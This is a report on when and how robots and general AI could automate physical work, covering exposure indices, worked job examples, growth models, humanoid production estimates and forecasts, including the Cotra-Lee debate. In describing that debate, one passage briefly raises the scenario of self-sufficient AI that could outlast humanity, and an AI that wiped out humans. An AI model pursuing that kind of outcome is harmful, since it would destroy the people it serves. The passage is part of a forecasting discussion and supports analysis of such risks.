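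The ranking is fairly robust. When Sartor and colleagues repeated the rating with a second language model, the scores for occupations correlated at 0.98 with the originals. They advise readers to trust the order of the jobs but not the absolute scores.

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, found nearly the opposite order, scoring tasks on features suggested by Moravec's paradox, including how much tacit knowledge they require and how much data exists on them. Maintenance, farming and construction were the least exposed. The two results are compatible because Schaal's index reflects how hard work is to automate, while Sartor and colleagues assume that robots already have the necessary capabilities. For example, a capable robot could do a great deal of construction work, but most of that work is hard to automate.

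### A warehouse picker, an electrician and a care worker

The table applies the method to three jobs. The shares of working time are round numbers for illustration, and the last row assumes a general AI with robots somewhat better than today's.

| Share of working time | Warehouse picker | Electrician | Care worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, records and diagnosis | 5% | 25% | 15% |
| Moving around, carrying and fetching | 60% | 15% | 15% |
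| Handling objects in plain view | 25% | 25% | 15% |
| Awkward handling, or touching a person | 10% | 35% | 40% |
| Keeping people company | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| Left to people (the two rows above) | 10% | 35% | 55% |

Warehouse picking is the closest of the three to full automation. Yee and colleagues put order fillers among the jobs that robots could mostly do, and packing is one of the few kinds of work where robots can already compete on cost. Robots can do 97 per cent of it, according to 최. Wheeled machines already do much of the travelling in Amazon's warehouses.

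The main obstacle in picking is the variety of the goods. If each item has a 75 per cent chance of being suitable for the robot, as the figure for Amazon's Vulcan suggests, the robot can complete only 32 per cent of four-item orders by itself. A warehouse can get around this by storing the awkward items in a separate area staffed by people. A general AI would also be better at working out how to grip an unfamiliar item, so the remaining problems would be mostly cost and speed.

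A general AI could do much of an electrician's thinking, such as reading the drawings and working out why a circuit keeps tripping. A robot would still have to reach the fault, which may be up a ladder or in a crawl space. It would also have to pull flexible cable through a wall and tighten terminals it may not be able to see. Drilling overhead also takes force. A person braced against something firm can push about three times as hard as one standing free, so a robot might have to clamp itself to the building.

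Old buildings make all of this harder because no two are wired alike. According to Anthropic, today's robots can do little of the work in general repair jobs, even in highly controlled environments. Wiring mistakes are also more dangerous than a picking robot dropping a box, because a loose connection behind a wall can start a fire months later. Employers and insurers would therefore want a long record of safe work before letting a robot wire a house without a person checking it.

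Care work is hard to automate because the robot has to handle people, who may be frail, move suddenly or refuse help. Atlas's sustained payload of 30 kilograms is less than half the weight of most adults. A ceiling hoist can lift the person, but someone still has to fit the sling without hurting or frightening them. A legged robot could also fall on a resident. Robots could more easily deliver meals, move laundry and check corridors at night, which would leave staff more time for residents.

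Some residents will also want a person to look after them. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, thinks enough computing could make up for the lack of a human touch. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) gives the example of an AI therapist that knows the patient perfectly, never gets tired and is always available. The argument is reasonable for advice and diagnosis, where a better answer may matter more than who gives it. It is much weaker for washing or dressing someone, because the contact is part of the service and more computing doesn't make a robot's hands gentler.

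### Changing the work or fitting the robot to it

An employer can buy a robot that fits the existing workplace or change the work to suit a simpler machine. The consultancy Bain favours humanoids for existing sites, partly because they can switch between many activities. This helps a small workshop with 20 different jobs for a robot, each lasting a few minutes.

Binder points out that production demands dexterity today because engineers designed every process around workers with hands. Designers can mount tools directly on a robot's arm, and they can also change the product. If parts slide into place on locating pins and connect through plugs that a machine can reach, the robot doesn't have to align them by feel.

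Other changes move the difficult work somewhere easier. A factory can build and test a whole electrical room, then ship it to the construction site, where an electrician or a robot only has to connect the main cables. Maintenance can work similarly, as it already does in aviation and data centres, where someone replaces the entire faulty module and a workshop repairs it.

The cost of redesign, like the time spent setting up a robot, matters less when a company can spread it over many repetitions. If redesigning a connection costs $200,000, a factory that makes a million of them pays 20 cents each. A contractor with 100 to make would pay $2,000 each and would do better to hire an electrician. General AI would reduce the cost of engineering much more than the cost of new moulds and rebuilt walls.

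Existing buildings and equipment also last a long time. If owners replaced 2 per cent of a country's buildings each year, about 82 per cent would still be the old kind after ten years. Old equipment matters less in a rapidly growing industry. After capacity doubles three times, at least seven eighths of the factories are new, and designers can plan these for robots from the start. Redesign therefore works well for new factories but poorly for home repairs.

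### What the remaining work would hold back

Even if machines did most of the work, a shortage of people for the remaining tasks could limit output. Suppose that everything an economy produces takes 100 hours of work, and machines take over all but five of them. If the people who used to work 100 hours now spend all their time on the remaining tasks, they can support 20 times as much output. More generally, if a share s of the work still needs people, output can grow by a factor of

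G = 1/s

before labour becomes scarce again. Binder uses the same example of one task in 20 and expects people to have worked out how to automate the rest by the time output has grown 20-fold.

The formula depends on several assumptions. The economy must be able to build as many machines as it needs, and the mix of goods has to stay the same. Every worker must also be able and willing to do the remaining tasks, which must take no longer than before. Relaxing the last two conditions gives

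G = f / (s·k)

where f is the number of people available for the remaining work, relative to the original workforce, and k is how long that work takes compared with before.

| Case, with 5% of the work left to people | f | k | Possible growth in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| All workers move to the remaining tasks | 1 | 1 | 20-fold |
| Only a fifth of them can do these tasks | 0.2 | 1 | 4-fold |
| Travel triples the time per task | 1 | 3 | 6.7-fold |
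| Both of these problems | 0.2 | 3 | 1.3-fold |
| Workers from other sectors triple the workforce | 3 | 1 | 60-fold |

The fourth row contains the strongest objection to Binder's example. The last few per cent of the work may be scattered across many sites and require skills that few people have. In the warehouse, the awkward items are all in one area, so a small team can deal with them all day. But a technician who travels 20 minutes to each ten-minute repair spends three times as long on the job as the repair itself takes, and expensive machines may stand idle until the technician arrives.

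Remote control wouldn't help much, because a person would be working through the same robot body. But companies could reduce the problem a good deal by building factories close together, keeping spare machines and replacing whole modules, so that most repairs could wait for a scheduled visit. Higher wages for scarce skills would encourage more people to train. The 1.3-fold limit is therefore unlikely to last, but it shows that 5 per cent of the work can matter far more than the simple formula suggests.

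The kind of work that remains matters as well as the amount. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires the amount of that work, or the value of an extra unit of it, to grow without limit too. Restrepo's possible examples include producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and delivering goods. Supplementary work, which may include hospitality and crafts, can stay at a fixed level without holding back the rest of the economy or becoming extremely expensive.

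By this distinction, needing human electricians to repair power stations would constrain growth much more than needing human waiters. If robots could do neither job, the economy could keep growing with the same number of waiters, but without more electricians it would eventually run short of electricity.

Restrepo proves that an economy with general AI and ever-growing computing resources eventually automates all bottleneck work. If only people did a bottleneck task, the amount of it would stay fixed while everything else grew, so its value would rise until even a very expensive machine was worth using. Suppose a robot could do an hour of an electrician's work connecting hidden cables for $500. A company would keep hiring electricians at $50 an hour, but it would switch to robots if a shortage pushed electricians' wages above $500 an hour.

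The proof assumes that a machine can do every kind of work at some finite cost. For physical work, Restrepo assumes that computers can control the necessary machines, and counts the energy they use together with the computing. The result is a good reason to think that high costs wouldn't block growth forever, but it can't show that engineers will be able to build a suitable robot. It also describes the long run and gives no estimate of how many years a bottleneck might last.

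### How fast an automated economy could grow

Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. The estimate uses US input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion data on the buildings and equipment each industry uses. Binder used a calculation devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which all the necessary industries could grow together.

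A simplified example with one industry shows why the rate is so high. Suppose machines worth $100 produce $80 of goods a year after paying for materials, and $10 worth of the machines wear out each year. If people consume four fifths of the output, as they do today, $16 is left for new machines. Of that, $10 replaces the worn-out ones, so the stock grows by 6 per cent a year and doubles in about 12 years. If all the output goes into machines, the stock grows by 70 per cent a year and doubles in about 16 months.

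Investing that much makes little sense today, because nobody would be available to run the extra factories. Robots would remove that limit. According to Binder, an economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months. The fastest doubling time is longer once the time needed to build factories is included, but it is still well under two years.

Robots and computer chips account for such a small fraction of total output that making them ten times as expensive would not significantly affect the growth rate. This weakens the argument that expensive or short-lived robot bodies would prevent rapid growth. A robot hand that wears out in two months is a serious problem for a company deciding whether to replace a $30-an-hour worker, but a fully automated economy could afford to keep making replacements.

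*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by the research organization Forethought, reaches a similar figure with a simpler method. Each year, US manufacturing adds value equal to about half of its physical capital, so it would need about two years to produce as much capital as it already has. Forethought expects abundant AI labour to shorten this to about a year or less. The two estimates aren't fully independent, because Forethought credits Binder with helping to suggest this method.

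Both estimates assume that robots can do all the work, so neither is evidence that they can. They also describe an economy that already has the right mix of robots, factories and power plants. Binder expects that, starting from today's economy, overall production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

Under the 1/s formula, output could grow 20-fold before the last 5 per cent of work limited it, if all workers could help with that work. At one doubling a year, engineers would have a little over four years to automate it. If the remaining work were the scattered, skilled kind in the fourth row of the table, the economy would reach its limit in about five months, so even a small number of hard-to-automate repair tasks could slow the early expansion considerably.

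### People directed by AI

Until robots can do the remaining tasks, a general AI could direct people to do them. Forethought expects this to be the first stage of rapid industrial growth because it needs no new robots. Workers would wear a phone or similar device with a camera and microphone, so the AI could watch them work and advise them in real time. The AI could also plan whole factories and coordinate large projects.

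Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold:

| Source of the increase | Factor |
|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2 |
| Better-run organizations | About 3 |
| More manual workers | About 2 |
| Total | About 10 |

Multiplying the factors gives 12, which Forethought rounds to 10. The first factor is based partly on studies in which the best workers in a company produced 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker. The second comes from the finding that top companies are about three times as productive as the average one. For the third, Forethought assumes that many office workers would switch to manual work once AI had taken over their jobs. Forethought calls the paper a rough research note and says it is uncertain about the size of these gains.

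The tenfold estimate is probably too high. Top companies tend to have better workers and equipment as well as better management, so multiplying the first two factors counts some of the same advantage twice. AI advice alone can't give every company the best machines. If only half of each gain were real, the factors would be 1.5, 2 and 1.5, and output would rise 4.5-fold. New workers would also need tools and places to work, which take time to build.

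AI guidance could still help people with the work robots do worst. If it halved the time people needed for the remaining 5 per cent of the work, the maximum increase in output in the simplest case would rise from 20-fold to 40-fold. Guidance would also let more people do skilled repairs. A former accountant with a camera and an earpiece could replace a standard circuit breaker if the AI identified the right one, checked that the power was off and explained each step.

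Guidance is less useful when a task requires manual skill. An AI can tell the accountant which hidden nut to tighten, but the accountant still has to learn how a crossed thread feels. Many workers would also object to an AI that watches every movement, and care workers would bring its camera into residents' bedrooms and bathrooms.

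## Forecasts of when physical work will be automated

A forecast of when robots will do a job can refer to when a robot can first do it, when robots can do it more cheaply than people, or when robots do most of it.

Suppose a robot first manages to clean hotel rooms in 2028, at a cost of $60 for the work a human cleaner does in an hour for $30. If the robot's cost falls by 20 per cent a year, it becomes cheaper than the cleaner in 2031. If robots then do 1 per cent of the work and their share doubles every year, it passes one half in 2036. Forecasters who agree on all of this could still give different dates for the automation of hotel cleaning, depending on whether they mean when a robot can first do the work, when it becomes cheaper than a person, or when robots do most of the work.

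A technology can work long before it is widely used. According to Anthropic's study, robots can already do about three quarters of physical tasks in some setting, but they compete on cost in only 0.3 per cent of job tasks. Waymo gave its first driverless ride in 2015 and still provides only a small share of American car journeys. In a scorecard of predictions dating back to 2018, Brooks distinguishes the speed of new research ideas, of hype, of large-scale deployment and of change in the wider economy. He thinks many people wrongly expect all four to be the same.

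### Cotra and Lee on AI without people

In 2026 the magazine Asterisk published a debate between Cotra and Lee about self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems that could keep running and make more copies of themselves if every human died. Such systems would need robots to run the mines, power plants and chip factories they depend on. Cotra is interested in this milestone partly because an AI that wiped out humanity before reaching it would also destroy itself.

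Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens. Cotra had already made the ten-year forecast in January 2026 in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter she edits, and added that it might happen within five years.

Self-sufficiency doesn't correspond to any of the three dates. It is harder than automating most manual work, because no people would be left to do the rest. But it doesn't require robots that can wait tables or look after the elderly, and the robots could be slower and more expensive than people.

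In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes three milestones. "Adequacy" is the point at which machines can barely keep an industry going without people. At "parity", removing the machines would hurt output more than removing the people, and at "supremacy", removing the people would increase output. Cotra warns that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the number of years forecast.

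"Self-sufficient AI" roughly means AI that is adequate for the work in the industries that produce AI. Lee mostly discusses robots that are cost-effective and easy to repair, which is a higher standard. This difference may explain some of the gap between the two forecasts, but probably not 40 years of it.

### Why the two forecasts are so far apart

The largest cause of the differences between forecasts is disagreement over whether control or bodies hold robots back. If Cotra is right that control is the main problem, better AI would make existing humanoids useful and give manufacturers a reason to build many more. Lee thinks nobody has yet built a prototype with the abilities, cost and durability of a human body. He expects that producing 100 million to a billion robots will take another 10 to 20 years after the first such prototype.

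Manufacturers shipped humanoids at a rate of about 64,000 a year in the third quarter of 2026. If they made that many in the first year and doubled production every year, they would have made 100 million in just under 11 years and a billion in 14. If production doubled every six months, they would reach those totals in about 6 and 7.5 years. Lee's range is not pessimistic about production, since it is close to what annual doubling would give if it started now. The two differ mainly on whether that doubling can start with today's robot bodies.

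Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate such a trend once everyone agreed the robots' bodies were good enough. Lee accepted that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production grows rapidly, but said ease of repair is a separate problem. If robots broke down weekly and every 100 needed five technicians, as estimated earlier, 100 million robots would need 5 million technicians. Lee agreed that an AI could manage with unreliable robots if it needed only a thousand of them.

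Lee also expects the last 1 per cent of tasks to need many people, because those tasks are scattered and someone has to be on site, whether at a particular mine in Chile, up a telephone pole or in a crawl space. Cotra suggested that a few thousand people might be enough to support millions of robots, while Lee thought it could take millions of people or more.

Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on the work of tens of millions of people. If the number is 30 million and robots take over 99 per cent of the work, 300,000 people would still be needed, or 900,000 if travel triples the time each task takes. If robots did 99.99 per cent, 3,000 people would be needed, before counting travel. Lee points out that Waymo's software handled 99 per cent of cases correctly ten years ago, and that it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99 per cent.

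Lee's other main example is Starship, a company whose wheeled, box-shaped delivery robots travel along pavements at 4 miles an hour. Six years before the debate, Lee saw them delivering lunches at George Mason University in Virginia and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee thinks the hardware needed no major breakthrough. He suspects that the engineering needed to make the robots reliable, the human labour of maintaining them and thin profit margins slowed their spread.

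Starship is good evidence that a working robot can take many years to spread, but a lunch delivery is worth only a few dollars. The debate's moderator, Clara Collier, argued that the incentive to automate a chip factory is much stronger. Lee doubted that automation would make such a factory run much faster, because he expects machines already do most of the routine work. Cotra replied that the main gain would come from building more factories, because chip production can't keep up with demand.

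In the January post, Cotra wrote that regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks should delay AI's widespread adoption within the AI industry by no more than a couple of years once AI has the necessary abilities. This is plausible for AI companies and chip designers, which already automate their own work aggressively, but less so for quartz mines and power stations, which have older equipment. Power stations are also much more strictly regulated.

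Lee and Cotra also disagree about know-how. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra argues that AI might do better because companies will have trained it on much of this work for profit, and because future AI may learn unfamiliar tasks quickly by trial and error.

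Cotra's forecast does not depend entirely on robots. Very intelligent AI might direct laboratory research that leads to tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks it could take decades. He notes that engineers can build airliners but are nowhere close to building an artificial bird that is as efficient as a real one and can land on a branch.

### Forecasts that assume general AI

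Other forecasters ask how quickly robots would take over physical work if general AI already existed. Forethought expects AI to direct human workers first, then robots to run factories that make more robots, and finally very small machines to build things at the scale of atoms. It expects physical automation to start later than cognitive automation and to proceed more slowly at first, because a new AI model can run in millions of copies at once, while the first million robots would take years to build.

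For the second stage, Forethought estimates how long the number of robots would take to double. One method compares a factory's annual output with the value of its equipment, and gives about a year. The other calculates how soon a robot could pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night and is twice as productive as an average worker does six times as much, so its work is worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months.

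Forethought lengthens this estimate to between one and two years, because the robot factories also have to be built, and building them in weeks would be extremely expensive. It then shortens the estimate to about a year or less, because AI would replace the paid office work that goes into making a robot. The starting figure depends heavily on the robot's output. If the robot worked at half human speed instead of twice human speed, its work would be worth $60,000 a year and the robot would take 20 months to pay for itself, not counting the cost of new factories.

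The main text of Forethought's paper gives an initial doubling time of about a year for the number of robots, but its appendix concludes that it is "a few years". Forethought also expects growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. The table gives the time for nine doublings, a roughly 500-fold increase.

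| First doubling | Constant growth rate | Growth rate doubles after every five doublings | Growth rate doubles after every three doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9 years | 7 years | 5¼ years |
| 2 years | 18 years | 14 years | 10½ years |
| 3 years | 27 years | 21 years | 15¾ years |

The acceleration can't continue forever. Forethought estimates a limit from how fast animals reproduce. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Forethought suggests that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks. The anim ​examples show that physics allows fast replication, but they are very weak evidence that engineers could build machines that replicate as fast and also make everything else in the economy.

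The first doublings could be faster than the table suggests, because companies can convert existing factories. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) examined this early period for the research group Epoch AI. They asked how many humanoids factories could be making by the end of 2030 if robots suddenly became able to do most manual tasks at the end of 2027.

One estimate of humanoid robot production is based on past surges in demand. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War, and then 2.8-fold a year. In the most comparable cases, the surge multiplied the annual growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Applying the same increase to humanoids gives production of 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

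Denain and Rivière then looked at what factories would need and got lower numbers. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China and at least two years in most Western countries, but converting an American car plant takes six to ten months. The scarcest parts are precision gearboxes. If robot makers bought all of the world's current output, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year. The earlier figure of 120,000 was lower because it counted only gearboxes used in industrial arms and assumed 30 per humanoid, whereas Denain and Rivière assume about 22.

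Their design has simple hands. They note that complex hands could triple the number of gearboxes per robot. If all the extra gearboxes were strain-wave gears, the current supply would be enough for only about 200,000 robots a year.

Denain and Rivière conclude that building 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible if gearbox production expands aggressively, and more than 15 million possible only if things go unusually well. These estimates leave out help from superintelligent AI or the robots themselves, so general AI could raise them.

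Even so, this would fall far short of automating most manual work. If 10 million robots worked around the clock at half of human output, they would do the work of about 20 million full-time workers, well under 1 per cent of the world's workforce. Binder also expects the build-out to take several years, since the robots must be made. Designers could improve the robots during those years, so poor hands on the first models might not add to the delay.

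The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expects much faster automation. According to *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, he thinks superintelligent AI would create a robot economy within months, partly by converting car factories. But if conversion alone takes six to ten months, as it does today, production could barely have started by then. To meet his timeline, superintelligent AI would have to speed up the conversion and get around the shortage of gearboxes.

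### Expert surveys

The best-known expert surveys focus more on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive than on robots. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) and members of the public, surveyed between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047.

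The survey's definition of AGI excludes physical work. It requires AI to outperform 90 per cent of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If building enough robots took another five to ten years after that, most manual work would not be automated until the late 2050s. Much of the gap between this date and Cotra's forecast therefore comes from different views about AI rather than about robots.

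The panel may be too cautious about AI. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, the best model would have an 80 per cent success rate on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos reached 3.1 hours at the same success rate on 8 May, before the survey closed.

In a 2025 round that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarizes, the panel's median expert expected driverless vehicles to provide 20 per cent of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030. The public expected 12 per cent.

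Forecasts can differ by decades depending on how the question is worded. In a survey of AI researchers in autumn 2023, the combined forecast was a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but the date for a 50 per cent chance that every occupation would be fully automatable was 2116. The two achievements are almost the same, since an occupation consists of tasks. Both questions were about what machines could do, not what employers would use them for.

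### Forecasting platforms

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has more specific questions about robots. *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* is about ability. *Questions by exmateriae*, a list by one of the site's forecasters, includes a similar question about building a small house. *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new* adds a price limit, and *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) is about sales.

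| Question | Date of forecast | Forecasters | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will robots on the market be able to build a personal computer on their own? | June 2026 | 19 | August 2030 |
| When will general-purpose robots manage to build a small house without human help? | December 2026 | 16 | August 2032 |
| Will a general-purpose robot that learns new tasks from video cost under $20,000 before 2030? | July 2026 | 112 | 74% |
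| How many humanoids will companies sell for domestic tasks before 2031? | October 2025 | 23 | 3.47 million |
| Will anyone launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | December 2026 | 31 | 80% |

These groups of forecasters are small, and most of the questions leave out how well the robots work. For example, a $20,000 robot could learn from video and still be too slow to be worth buying. But the forecast for that question rose from 45 per cent in October 2025 to 74 per cent nine months later, which suggests that recent progress has impressed forecasters.

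The sales forecast looks too high for an ordinary market. If shipments grew by the same percentage each year, from about 54,000 in 2026 to the 510,000 that IDC expects in 2030, manufacturers would have shipped only about 1.1 million humanoids for all purposes over those five years.

In December 2025, bettors on Manifold, who mostly use play money, put the chance of a reliable, general household robot being developed by the start of 2030 at 49 per cent (*Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*). The robot only has to exist and do household chores reliably, not sell in large numbers. Bank of America expects the use of humanoids in the home to develop in the 2040s, according to Fortune (2026). The two forecasts are compatible because Bank of America's is about widespread use rather than the first reliable robot.

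Employment forecasts come closest to predicting when robots will do most of the work, and Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* publishes them. In early December 2026, the median forecast was that total US employment would fall by 0.5 per cent by 2030 and 4 per cent by 2035. The forecasters expect robots to begin displacing warehouse workers by 2035, even though studies of exposure to language models rate these jobs as fairly safe. Even if a robot can build a house in 2032, most builders could therefore still have jobs in 2035.

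Few forecasting questions about robots have reached their deadlines. One that has is Metaculus' *Will China be able to mass produce humanoid robots* (2024), on which 124 forecasters in September 2025 gave a 95 per cent chance that China could do so by the end of 2025. Manufacturers worldwide made about 16,000 humanoids that year, most of them in China, so the forecast was right if mass production means thousands of robots.

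Manifold's *Will we see autonomous humanoid farmer robots by the end of 2025?* resolved to "no" in January 2026. A "yes" required a humanoid that could plant rice for a full day without help, as a farm worker does. The market was tiny, but the two results fit the general pattern that humanoids have been easier to make than to put to useful work.

In June 2025, 151 Metaculus forecasters gave Tesla a 10 per cent chance of making 1,000 identical autonomous humanoids before 2028. By August 2026 Tesla was building several hundred a week, so the number is no longer the obstacle. But the humanoids in its factories still work under supervision, so this result, too, may depend on what counts as autonomous.

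### Double counting

Forecasters use investment as evidence that robots will improve and that factories will expand. But sales and investment can seem to confirm each other, because developers use investors' money to buy robots for research and data collection. These purchases raise shipment figures, which attract more investors. In June 2026 the venture investor Chibo Tang told Fortune (2026) that uses for humanoids were still very limited, and that manufacturers could not really move to mass production without more demand.

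Bank of America's report forecasting 3 billion humanoids by 2060 cites a Counterpoint projection that warehouses, car plants and other factories will account for 72 per cent of humanoid installations by 2027. Counterpoint found that manufacturing and warehousing received only 18 per cent in the first half of 2026. Shipments are growing quickly, but growth in entertainment robots is poor evidence for a forecast about factory work.

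Feasibility assessments cause a different kind of double counting. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50 per cent chance that robots will be able to do a job by 2035, and a 60 per cent chance that they will then be cheaper than people. The combined chance is 30 per cent. But if the forecaster had already ruled out very expensive robots when choosing the 50 per cent, this calculation counts cost twice. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 60 per cent chance of having enough robots by 2043, conditional on cheap AI. Reducing that figure for the risk that AI stays expensive would count the risk twice.

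Forecasts that agree may also share a source. Epoch AI published the estimates by Denain and Rivière alongside a series of questions about robots that it created with Metaculus. Forecasters on one of these questions, about military robots, cite the same ten-month doubling time for four-legged robots that Denain and Rivière give. The Metaculus question *What will the percent change in people employed as laborers and movers* lists another Epoch AI report among its key factors. If Epoch AI's figures are wrong, the Metaculus forecasts are likely to be wrong in the same direction.

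### What would change Cotra's and Lee's minds

Cotra would forecast a later date for the robot route if general-purpose robot control stagnated over the next couple of years. So far it has not, and progress on Playground's benchmarks sped up in the autumn of 2026.

Cotra would also want to know how quickly robot hands are improving and whether $100 million would be enough to develop a great one. If so, good hands may be lacking today because nobody has had enough reason to pay for them. A third indicator is how much machines, humanoid or not, have taken over the work of making chips and generating electricity. Cotra would like someone to estimate how many people AI production still needs and track the number over time.

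Lee would watch the number of humanoids, their abilities, and especially their cost and ease of repair. If the number rose quickly, he would take that as a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were not very good. Cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after engineers put bigger knobs on the machines the robots operate. If robotics advanced quickly but companies built few humanoids, Lee would conclude that people were still essential, because specialized robots usually leave the last part of a job to someone on site.

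Humanoid production is moving in the direction that would change Lee's mind. If shipments in the last quarter of 2026 only match those in the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, more than three times the 2025 figure. But Lee means robots that can replace a growing share of the workforce, and most of the humanoids being shipped are used to entertain visitors, do research or collect training data. Lee puts the most weight on how long robots work between repairs, which is also the hardest indicator to check because manufacturers publish almost nothing about it.
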